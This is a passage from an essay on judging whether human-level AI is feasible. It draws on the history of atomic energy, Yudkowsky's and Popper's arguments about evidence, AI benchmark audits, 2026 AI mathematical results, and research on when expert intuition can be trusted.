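Atomic energy is the other famous case. In September 1933 Rutherford, by then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association that hopes of power from the atom were moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as limiting this claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933), published in his native New Zealand, left out these limits and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. But Rutherford sometimes went further himself. A 1939 biography quotes him as believing that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

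He was right about the process he was discussing. His colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had split lithium by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used 10¹⁴ electronvolts for each split, about six million times the energy released.

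Other experts were divided. The physicist I. I. Rabi agreed with Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the goal of releasing nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, had expected for decades that people would succeed. The optimists were right about the outcome, but as Badash and colleagues point out, they seem not to have considered splitting heavy elements, the method that eventually worked.

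Rutherford's public statements may not have been sincere. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes the historian John Jenkin's theory that Rutherford was playing down a weapon he feared. Rutherford had told a senior defence official around 1930 that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence, which supports the theory. But he had also assured a friend in a private letter that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This reverses the existence argument by inferring that something can't be done because nature hasn't done it. Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission, at first dismissed a chain reaction in 1939 for a similar reason, because uranium deposits still existed. But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained natural chain reactions about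 two billion years ago.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of an element that would emit two neutrons for every one it absorbed. The number of neutrons would double each round, and after 80 rounds there would be 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply, because the reaction would supply its own projectiles.

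Russell (the AI researcher whom Clarke's law was supposed to support) used this story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to argue that the crucial idea can come within hours of an authority calling something impossible. But Szilard had not identified an element that would sustain a chain reaction. He first suggested beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that Szilard's 1934 patent relied on particles nobody had observed, and that the proposed beryllium reaction would have used up energy. He concludes that physicists at the time could reasonably have dismissed the proposal.

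Szilard himself gave up in December 1938, when he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which turned out to mean that the nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to disregard his letter.

Enrico Fermi, who had led the research on neutrons, was still doubtful. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that his first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he said he meant that it was a remote possibility, about 10 per cent. By April, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that each fission released between two and four neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago.

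### "Fifty years away"

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people who will make it until shortly before it happens. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Fermi had doubts less than four years before his reactor worked.

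Yudkowsky thinks that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it". People feel that way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so the remark is almost no evidence for either (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). He acknowledges that it is therefore no sign that the breakthrough is near. Most experts are also poorly placed to judge, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know. For example, few other people knew about the reactor Fermi was building.

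He adds that experts judge difficulty by their present tools. He estimates that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier. At a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The second forecast held for two years, but a program reached 90 per cent a few months later.

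This argument has the same selection problem, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came sooner than an expert expected. Other expected breakthroughs, such as commercial fusion power, have repeatedly failed to arrive.

A reader's comment under the essay makes a subtler objection, that a forecaster can say "fifty years" two years before the event without having reasoned badly. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the winning roll. If a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the correct average forecast is likewise always fifty years, and the chance that it happens within the next two is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. Fermi's 10 per cent may also have been reasonable, since things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. The objection shows that an expert's surprise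 doesn't prove incompetence, but it supports Yudkowsky's practical point that something forecast to take fifty years on average can still happen within two.

Experts can be informative even when they are wrong about dates. In the year Wilbur Wright guessed that human flight was fifty years away, he had already identified control as the main unsolved problem, which was much more useful than his guess.

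The essay's title refers to a further claim about behaviour. In a 1968 experiment, students alone in a room that filled with smoke usually reported it, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke rarely did. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky thinks no event will make it acceptable to respond to AGI before it arrives. Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that social permission can grow gradually, and that people became cautious about climate change and the ozone layer without any single alarm. Her objection does not affect his argument about forecasting.

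### What precedent can add

Past mistakes can weaken experts' testimony, but they can't turn it into evidence for the opposite view. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that human-level AI is possible. She believes that experts would call it impossible 90 per cent of the time if it were impossible, and 30 per cent of the time if it were possible. When they do call it impossible, her confidence should fall to 25 per cent. If she then concludes from the history of flight that experts would call it impossible 90 per cent of the time in either case, her confidence should return to 50 per cent. To become more confident than that, she needs an argument about AI itself, such as the one from the brain.

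People can also find a precedent for either side. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared AI with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. Brooks expected human-level AI to be harder and to take hundreds of years. He picked a slow case and supporters of AI pick fast ones, but neither choice shows which group AI belongs to.

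The same collection lists more direct arguments, such as that current methods need too much data or don't build models of cause and effect. AI Impacts defines current methods as those that need no qualitatively new ideas, so even a sound argument of this kind would not rule out methods that do need them. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since the list of long-standing failures includes answering open-ended questions, which language models now do routinely.

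The history is most useful as a guide to where an argument might fail. Landgrebe and Smith's argument from a survey of mathematical methods depends on the questionable premise that nobody will find another method. An argument from a theorem, such as van Rooij and colleagues', might fail in the step from the mathematics to real people and machines.

Direct evidence can quickly outweigh any of this. In January 1939 the physicist Luis Alvarez told Robert Oppenheimer that uranium atoms had split, and Oppenheimer "proved" to him that this was impossible. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the pulses from splitting atoms on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about power stations and bombs.

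## Whether experiment can settle the question in advance

Oppenheimer could change his mind within hours because uranium atoms were already splitting and he could see the evidence on a screen. No human-level AI exists to observe, so someone who asks whether it is possible can wait for one, test parts of the problem now, or reason from what people already know. People disagree about how much reasoning should change that person's view before test results are available.

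### One success, or any number of failures

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, described two kinds of statement that observation can either prove or refute, but not both. One white raven proves the *existential* statement "There are white ravens", but no number of black ones can refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. A white raven also refutes the *universal* statement "All ravens are black", which no number of black ravens can prove. Popper regarded laws of nature as universal statements and rewrote them as prohibitions, so that the conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine".

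One working human-level machine would prove that such machines can exist, just as one white raven would prove that white ravens exist. No number of failed projects could prove that such machines are impossible. The claim that they can exist is even harder to refute than the claim about ravens, because it could be true even if nobody ever built one.

In the 1920s Popper was apprenticed to a Viennese cabinetmaker, Adalbert Pösch, who relied on this asymmetry. Popper recalls in his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1974), that Pösch had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine and told him, "They say you can't make it, but once it's been made they'll talk different!" Pösch was right that a working model would have refuted the conservation of energy, and his failures to build one did not prove the law. He was still wasting his time, because the law had passed so many other tests.

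Experiments can count against the possibility of a machine that nobody has built. Observing a single raven can't contradict "there are white ravens", but the universal statement "all ravens are black" does, and scientists can test universal statements. If physicists established a law that ruled out human-level AI, every experiment supporting the law would also be evidence that such a machine is impossible. Penrose's proposal that the brain depends on processes no Turing machine can reproduce came close to such a law, although it would have ruled out human-level AI only on ordinary computers.

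Popper classed bare existential statements as metaphysics because no observation can refute them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives an example: failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. But adding detail can make an existential claim testable. The periodic table implied that there was an element with atomic number 72, and every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Searchers then knew what to look for and found hafnium. "Human-level AI is possible" is as vague as "element 72 exists somewhere", but people could soon test a more detailed claim, such as that a network of a particular design, trained on particular data, will pass a particular examination.

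### What a failure should do to belief

A failure that refutes nothing can still lower a credence. Suppose someone starts at even odds that human-level AI is feasible, and then learns that nobody has built it yet. If it is infeasible, this failure was certain. If it is feasible, there was some chance, s, that people would have succeeded by now. Her credence should become

(1 − s) ÷ ((1 − s) + 1)

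If s was 10 per cent, this is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47 per cent, so she should hardly change her mind. If s was 90 per cent, it is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9 per cent. The same failure gives different results only because success was more likely in the second case.

Yudkowsky writes in *When Science Can't Help* (2008) that absence of evidence is evidence of absence only to the degree that one could expect the evidence to appear. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would have reported remarkable recoveries and someone would have run a trial, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence that it doesn't. But dead animals rarely fossilize, so a missing fossil is only weak evidence that an intermediate species never lived.

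His main example is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Critics point out that nobody has revived a frozen mammal. Yudkowsky replies that nobody would expect present technology to do this even if future technology could, so the failure is very weak evidence against cryonics. He borrows Mike Li's comparison of these critics to someone who refuses to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. About 150,000 people die every day, and Yudkowsky thinks that waiting for proof may mean losing some who could be saved.

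Yudkowsky also separates "not proven" from "rejected". Suppose a drug trial with 1,000 patients finds that 57 per cent of those who took the drug recovered, and 56 per cent of those who didn't. Yudkowsky says this result shows that the drug does little or nothing, though some people would call it "not proven". Nobody can yet run the test for cryonics, so someone who dismisses it as unscientific is treating a missing result as a negative one.

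The rule removes an objection to cryonics but gives no reason to believe in it. The same defence would apply to any scheme too advanced to test, including many bad ones. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument, and he argues that whatever preserves the pattern of connections in a brain preserves the person. Researchers can already test part of this by checking under an electron microscope whether the connections in preserved brains have survived.

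Yudkowsky quotes a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy, apparently to a critic: "Your statements amount to saying that if AI is possible, it should be easy." Anyone who thinks decades of failure settle the matter is assuming that s was high. McCarthy had once been fairly close to thinking AI would be easy himself, when he and three others expected a significant advance from a single summer at Dartmouth. But researchers in 1970 had far less computing power than a modern phone, so s was probably low for them.

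### Whether a thought experiment is evidence

Yudkowsky thinks people should have a probability in mind before the decisive experiment, not only after it. His essay *Science Isn't Strict Enough* gives a medical example. Of 1,000 women who go for routine screening, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those get a positive result. So do 99 of the 990 who don't have it. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of cancer, or about 7.5 per cent. Her doctor can't withhold judgement because the test was indecisive, or assume she has cancer because that seems prudent. Yudkowsky holds that the same is true when people can't look up the starting figures and have to estimate them too.

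He came to this view through a mistake of his own. At 18 he believed that consciousness came from loops in time hidden in quantum gravity. The theory made testable predictions about structures inside neurons, so he could have spent ten years testing it, accepted a negative result and been a good scientist by the usual standards. Those standards gave him no way to tell beforehand that it was a poor theory to test. He admits that reasoning ahead of the evidence is much harder than accepting a clear result, and that one error in a hundred steps can lead to any conclusion. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all hundred were right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

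In 2015 a member of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, attacked this whole approach in a farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. He had been running a reading group on the essays, and the people replying call him Mark. His complaint was that they reach definite conclusions about AI and quantum physics from thought experiments alone. Mark accepts that a thought experiment can reveal that someone is confused, but he insists that it isn't evidence and shouldn't change what they believe about the world. He recommends a procedure for anyone who meets a persuasive one:

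1. Check whether your existing beliefs contradict each other.
2. Check whether there are data you haven't fully taken into account.
3. If neither helps, look for an experiment.
4. If nobody can do the experiment yet, act as if you don't know which theory is true.

He takes asteroid research as his model. People didn't know which asteroids might hit the Earth, what they were made of or how much damage they would do, so they built telescopes, sent out probes and fired projectiles at high speed to find out. He warned that if people reasoned from thought experiments alone, he could get them to believe almost anything they couldn't check.

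One commenter agreed that experiments are the best way to resolve a disagreement when possible, but warned that insisting on them would draw researchers towards questions that are easy to test and away from important ones that aren't. Experiments also don't show which hypotheses are worth testing.

Another commenter asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who has no idea might put the probability at 50 per cent. But only about one number in 15 near this size is prime, so she should lower her estimate to about 7 per cent. The number is odd, doesn't end in 5 and has digits that add up to 43, so 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, and she should raise her estimate to about 25 per cent. She has changed her mind twice, with good reason, without making any observation.

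Mark answered that mathematics is a special case and that questions about the real world need empirical evidence. But arguments about feasibility usually contain some mathematics. Newcomb's did, and anyone could have corrected it without an experiment by noticing that he had left speed out of his calculation of lift. Mark could accept this example, because the first two steps of his procedure are checking for contradictions and checking for neglected data, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

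A commenter called Valentine objected that picking out a hypothesis to test already means regarding it as more likely than most of its rivals. Someone else illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose the odds against a theory begin at 9,999,999 to 1. Reasoning reduces them to 99 to 1 against, and an experiment then turns them into 99 to 1 in favour. The reasoning has improved the odds by a factor of about 100,000, and the experiment by a factor of about 10,000. Scientists face something like this whenever the possible theories vastly outnumber the experiments they can run.

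They also argued about Einstein, who used thought experiments to introduce special relativity. Mark, a physicist by training, said that observation had proved Einstein right, and that Einstein had then spent decades following his intuition without success. Mark's opponents replied that nobody could have reached relativity by picking theories at random. Einstein's reasoning was good enough to find theories worth testing, but his later failures are a reason to insist on testing theories reached that way.

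The last step of Mark's procedure, "Act as if you don't know", is the weakest. It doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on a project, since a 1 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance are both cases of not knowing. Mark doesn't quite follow the advice himself. He supports cryonics over a rival method that would preserve only the information in a brain, because cryonics would work on either of two theories about what makes someone the same person, and because he doesn't think the rival is much more likely to succeed. The second reason requires comparing the chances of two untested procedures. Both opponents in this dispute favour cryonics, and neither reached that view by experiment.

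Mark is more convincing about people's habits. A reply to *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* says that the site's members let clever arguments change their minds too much, and quotes a lecture by Feynman. After an elegant argument about the conservation of energy, Feynman warned his students that "nature does not have to go along with our reasoning", and that perpetual motion might be possible after all, before telling them that experiments had confirmed the conclusion. An argument with several untested premises should change a credence less than a good experiment would, but it can still change it.

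### Predicting an invention in detail

Some knowledge about the future may be unobtainable by either method. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up the point in *After Virtue* (1981), where he imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the man explains the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. By explaining them he has invented the wheel, so he can no longer predict its invention.

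If this is right, nobody can predict in detail how a truly new kind of machine will work without inventing it. But the argument doesn't rule out vaguer predictions. The prophet could have said that people would one day move heavy loads without dragging them. For centuries people expected flying machines without knowing how one would fly. Turing described his machine by what it would do in conversation, and Szilard predicted a chain reaction before he knew of any element that could sustain one.

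A detailed design may also fail, as Langley's aircraft and Szilard's beryllium reaction did. So describing an invention is only part of showing that it is feasible. With AI the remaining part is unusually large, because engineers can write down an entire training procedure and still not know what the trained system can do until they run it.

This argument weakens the case of confident pessimists more than that of optimists. Anyone who says that no future method will work is also predicting how knowledge will grow, unless a theorem or a law of nature supports the claim.

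### What partial tests show

Engineers rarely have to finish a machine or rely on reasoning alone to find out whether it is possible, because they can test parts of it, as the Wrights did in their wind tunnel. For human-level AI, the parts are pieces of intellectual work, and Popper's asymmetry applies to each of them. A machine that does a piece of work proves that a machine can do it, but a failure shows only that this particular machine didn't. Experiments can therefore add to the list of things machines have been shown to do, but can't remove anything from it.

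Mazeika and colleagues introduced one such test, the *Remote Labor Index*, in October 2025. They gave AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, one of them also from Anthropic, scored about 21 per cent.

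In 2025 the agents failed on 97.5 per cent of the projects, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that machines could not do them. Failure on the remaining 58.7 per cent doesn't support that conclusion now. Human-level work also doesn't require a score of 100 per cent, because a second freelancer of equal skill would not match the first on every project.

Also in November 2026, AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject. As a test of what AI can do, a proof like this has an advantage over a score, because the system could not have seen the answer in its training data before anyone had found it.

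How much such results should raise someone's credence in human-level AI depends on why she doubted it. Suppose she thought that computers could only rearrange what people had already written. She should then have given an original proof of this importance perhaps a 1 per cent chance if her theory was right and a 20 per cent chance if it was wrong. Since the proof is 20 times as likely if the theory is wrong, seeing it should take her from even odds to 95 per cent confidence that the theory is wrong. Someone who doubts that a machine will ever have the practical sense to run a hospital ward learns much less from the proof.

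Landgrebe and Smith could accept the proof without giving up their thesis, which is about complex systems. Mathematics is far removed from a complex setting like a hospital ward. The freelance projects are harder to reconcile with their thesis, because no equation captures what a client wants. Even so, each project has a definite task and end. A better test of their view would be work that goes on for years while the circumstances change.

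Separate abilities also may not add up to one machine that has them all. A machine that proves theorems could be connected to another that edits videos, but something would still have to decide which of them should do what, notice when the result is wrong and try something else. This coordination is intellectual work too, and often the hardest part of a project. The Remote Labor Index tests some of it, since an agent has to get from the instructions to a finished product without a person managing it.

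### Scores that mislead

A test is only useful if it measures what people think it does. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do software engineering, and the best systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting the scores. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the wording or tests of 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

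These flaws push the scores in opposite directions, since memorised solutions raise them and tests that reject correct answers lower them. Landgrebe and Smith cite the audit as evidence that the benchmark overstated what AI could do, but the audit's most striking figure counts problems that models may have failed because the problems themselves were flawed. The figure also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept getting wrong, which is where one would expect to find the flawed ones.

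Landgrebe and Smith also discuss SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with programs that weren't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only some of the difference, and nobody knows how much.

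Other tests of AI models have similar problems. When researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method consistently detects when this has happened. AI models that grade other models' work also tend to prefer longer answers.

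Some companies also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. This raises the published score even if the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten such versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

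Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. They add that any fixed benchmark is a sample from the past, so a high score can't show that a model will still perform well when conditions change. That is true, but driving tests have the same limitation, and people still learn something from them. They learn more by watching the driver on unfamiliar roads.

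Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but provide no evidence that it is impossible. They are right not to treat the faults in benchmarks as proof of their thesis that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI. Each fault concerns one particular test, and no set of failures can prove a universal claim of this kind.

They do, however, predict that machines will fail if testers keep supplying new material that developers can't prepare for, because the machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training. An experiment could refute this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already counts against it if they mean it literally, because the text of that proof was not in any training data. But they don't say what score would count as coping. They are also confident that developers will learn to optimise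 for any test of this sort of reliability. If they are right, it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the test they propose.

### The versions that now have answers

Experiment has settled the question for many particular kinds of work. Machines can hold a conversation on almost any subject and write useful software, and they have helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. They do this work with existing means, so it is possible in every sense, including by a given date. Anyone who said that no machine could ever do it was wrong, and no later failure or faulty benchmark will change that.

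Whether human-level AI exists at the end of 2026 depends on the standard. It does not exist if the machine has to do *all* the intellectual work that people can do, because even the best-scoring system on the Remote Labor Index still falls short of professional quality on more than half of the projects. Chalmers's standard, the intelligence of an average human, is harder to apply. Very few people could have contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but many ordinary freelancers can finish projects that the same generation of machines gets wrong. An average of such different abilities depends on how each is weighted.

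Whether known methods can do the rest is still an open question. Laboratories test it each time they train a larger system. If progress stopped for a decade despite all the money and computing power now available, that would be much stronger evidence against known methods than the failures of the 1960s, because success would have been much more likely than it was then. A method that nobody has tried could still work.

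## What intuition is and when it can be trusted

While laboratories run those tests, people have to judge which designs are worth building and whether the goal is achievable. Much of that judgement is intuition, meaning that people reach it without steps they can state. But the word is used for at least three things. A nurse may sense that a baby is seriously ill before she can say why, because she has seen many sick babies. A philosopher may find that a claim seems true, or even necessarily true. A researcher may have a hunch that one line of work will succeed and another won't.

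### Trained recognition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions succeed. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but agreed about most things. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

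Chess masters are the standard example of expert intuition. By one estimate they know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years to learn and let them spot a good move without calculating every possibility. Klein found something similar in fire crew commanders. He had expected them to compare two options, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they noticed a problem. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

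Kahneman and Klein concluded that this kind of skill needs two conditions:

1. The environment is regular, so that there are stable links between what the judge can observe and what happens next.
2. The judge has had a long period of practice, with quick and clear feedback, in which to learn those links.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but good bets pay off over time, so a player can learn to recognise them. If the environment is irregular, or a person hasn't had enough opportunity to learn its patterns, a correct intuition is luck.

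Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a clear consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement is real but develops only under specifiable conditions.

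### Judging a machine that nobody has built

Someone who judges whether a new kind of machine is possible is in a very different position from a chess master.

| Judge | Are there reliable cues? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chess master | Yes, because the rules never change | Thousands of games, each over within hours |
| Fire commander | Mostly, because fires follow physical patterns | Many fires, with results in minutes |
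| AI researcher choosing the next experiment | Sometimes | Many experiments, with results in days or weeks |
| Anyone judging whether human-level AI is possible | Nobody knows | One case, perhaps settled decades later |

The second condition clearly fails, because nobody has practised on hundreds of proposed machines and found out soon afterwards which were possible. A short record also proves little. Suppose a scientist judges three proposed inventions in her career and is right about all three. Someone tossing a coin would do as well one time in eight, so among 800 scientists with no skill, about 100 would have perfect records.

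The first condition is harder to assess. The laws of nature are regular, but a judge also needs cues that separate feasible machines from infeasible ones. Newcomb wrongly took great weight as a cue that a flying machine was infeasible.

His skill as an astronomer didn't help him. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". Professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and neither they nor anyone else can easily see where the skill stops. This would explain why Wilbur Wright was right about control but wrong about dates, since he had practised flying gliders but had no comparable practice at predicting when inventions would arrive. Similarly, an AI researcher may have a good feel for which change to a network will help but no special ability to judge what AI can ultimately do. Surveys and forecasting tournaments test that ability more directly.

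### The sense that a claim must be true

Philosophers disagree about whether a claim's seeming true is evidence that it is true. Many of their examples resemble those in a paper Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In a simple case of this kind, adapted from one Bertrand Russell gave in 1948, a woman looks at a clock that has always been reliable, sees that it reads three and believes that it is three o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers judge that she doesn't *know* the time, although her belief is true and she has a good reason for it. Because of such cases, and without doing any experiment, most philosophers gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

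In a series of papers in the 1990s, George Bealer defended the use of intuitions as evidence. He argued that an intuition is a way things seem, rather than a belief. It resembles an optical illusion in which one line still looks longer after someone has measured both and found them equal. For example, it still seems to many people that every describable collection of things forms a set, although they know from Russell's paradox that this is false. Bealer also argued that accepting only experience as evidence is self-defeating, since no experience supports that rule and defending it requires intuitions about evidence. He thought intuitions are reliable because fully understanding a concept, such as knowledge, requires a tendency to apply it correctly.

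Even if Bealer is right, his defence gives little support to intuitions about machines. He distinguished the sense that a claim has to be true from expectations about how the physical world behaves, such as the expectation that a house will fall if someone undermines it. He also didn't think that people could discover what water is made of just by understanding the word "water". Similarly, whether a machine can run a hospital ward depends on facts that people can't discover just by understanding the concept of a machine.

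Timothy Williamson denied in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that philosophers have a special faculty of intuition. He thought they judge the clock case with the same ability people use to work out that they would have caught a train if they had left earlier. On his view, the evidence is that the woman doesn't know the time, not that this seems so to a philosopher. If he is right, someone's intuition about an imaginary machine is only as good as their knowledge of machines.

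Herman Cappelen went further in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012). He examined well-known thought experiments and argued that philosophers mostly defend their verdicts with arguments and don't treat intuitions as evidence. One objection is that every argument starts from premises, and some premises have no support except that they seem true.

Experimental philosophers study intuitions by surveying large numbers of people. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most of their Western students gave the standard verdict on a Gettier case, while most of their East Asian students gave the opposite one. Later studies did not find this difference. But in 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of a set of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. One would expect this from Kahneman and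 Klein's conditions, because philosophers get no feedback from outside philosophy on whether their verdicts are correct.

A feeling that something is impossible deserves particular suspicion, because being unable to imagine how it could happen feels much like seeing that it couldn't. Some of Turing's contemporaries were sure that a machine could never use words properly or do anything really new, and machines now do both.

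### Hunches about what to try

A researcher's hunch, unlike a philosophical intuition, can often be tested. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. On this view, people should use hunches to choose what to test and base their beliefs on the results.

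An idea can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an experiment costs £1,000 and success would be worth £100,000. If a chemist gives it a 2 per cent chance of success, the expected return is £2,000, so she should run it even though she expects it to fail.

However, her 2 per cent is itself a belief, and the hunch helped to produce it. If her past hunches about compounds have been right one time in 50, and compounds chosen at random work one time in 10,000, then the compound in her next hunch is about 200 times as likely to work as a random one. It would be a mistake to ignore that evidence until the test is done. A hunch can therefore support a belief if the person has a good record with hunches of the same kind, but nobody has such a record for the feasibility of new kinds of machine.

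Hunches also affect what people don't test. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if researchers all feel that a problem has no solution, few will look for one, and the lack of a solution will then seem to confirm the feeling.

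### The exponent that many expected to be 2

Mathematics is a good subject for checking hunches because a proof can settle them permanently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise in mathematicians. But mathematicians get most of their feedback from problems that people finish, and a famous conjecture may stay open for a century. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures within weeks, and some of the answers surprised the experts.

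The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2-by-2 matrices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, and then found a way to do it with seven. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the total grows as n^2.81.

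The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known figure to about 2.371, and many expected the true answer to be 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is achievable, and Pass (2026) found a more explicit one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. In outline, a faster method would make it possible to compress certain networks of calculations repeatedly, until they took less computation than another theorem allows. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76 at the true exponent, rather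 than by 4 as many had expected.

Some of the confidence that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2 came from taste. Chris Umans, who worked on the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that scientific thinking is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking. The record had also been falling for decades, from 3 to 2.81, 2.52 and 2.37. Those figures are all above 9/4 (2.25), so the record could have fallen in the same way whether the true exponent was 2 or 9/4, and the likelihood ratio of the trend between the two answers was close to 1.

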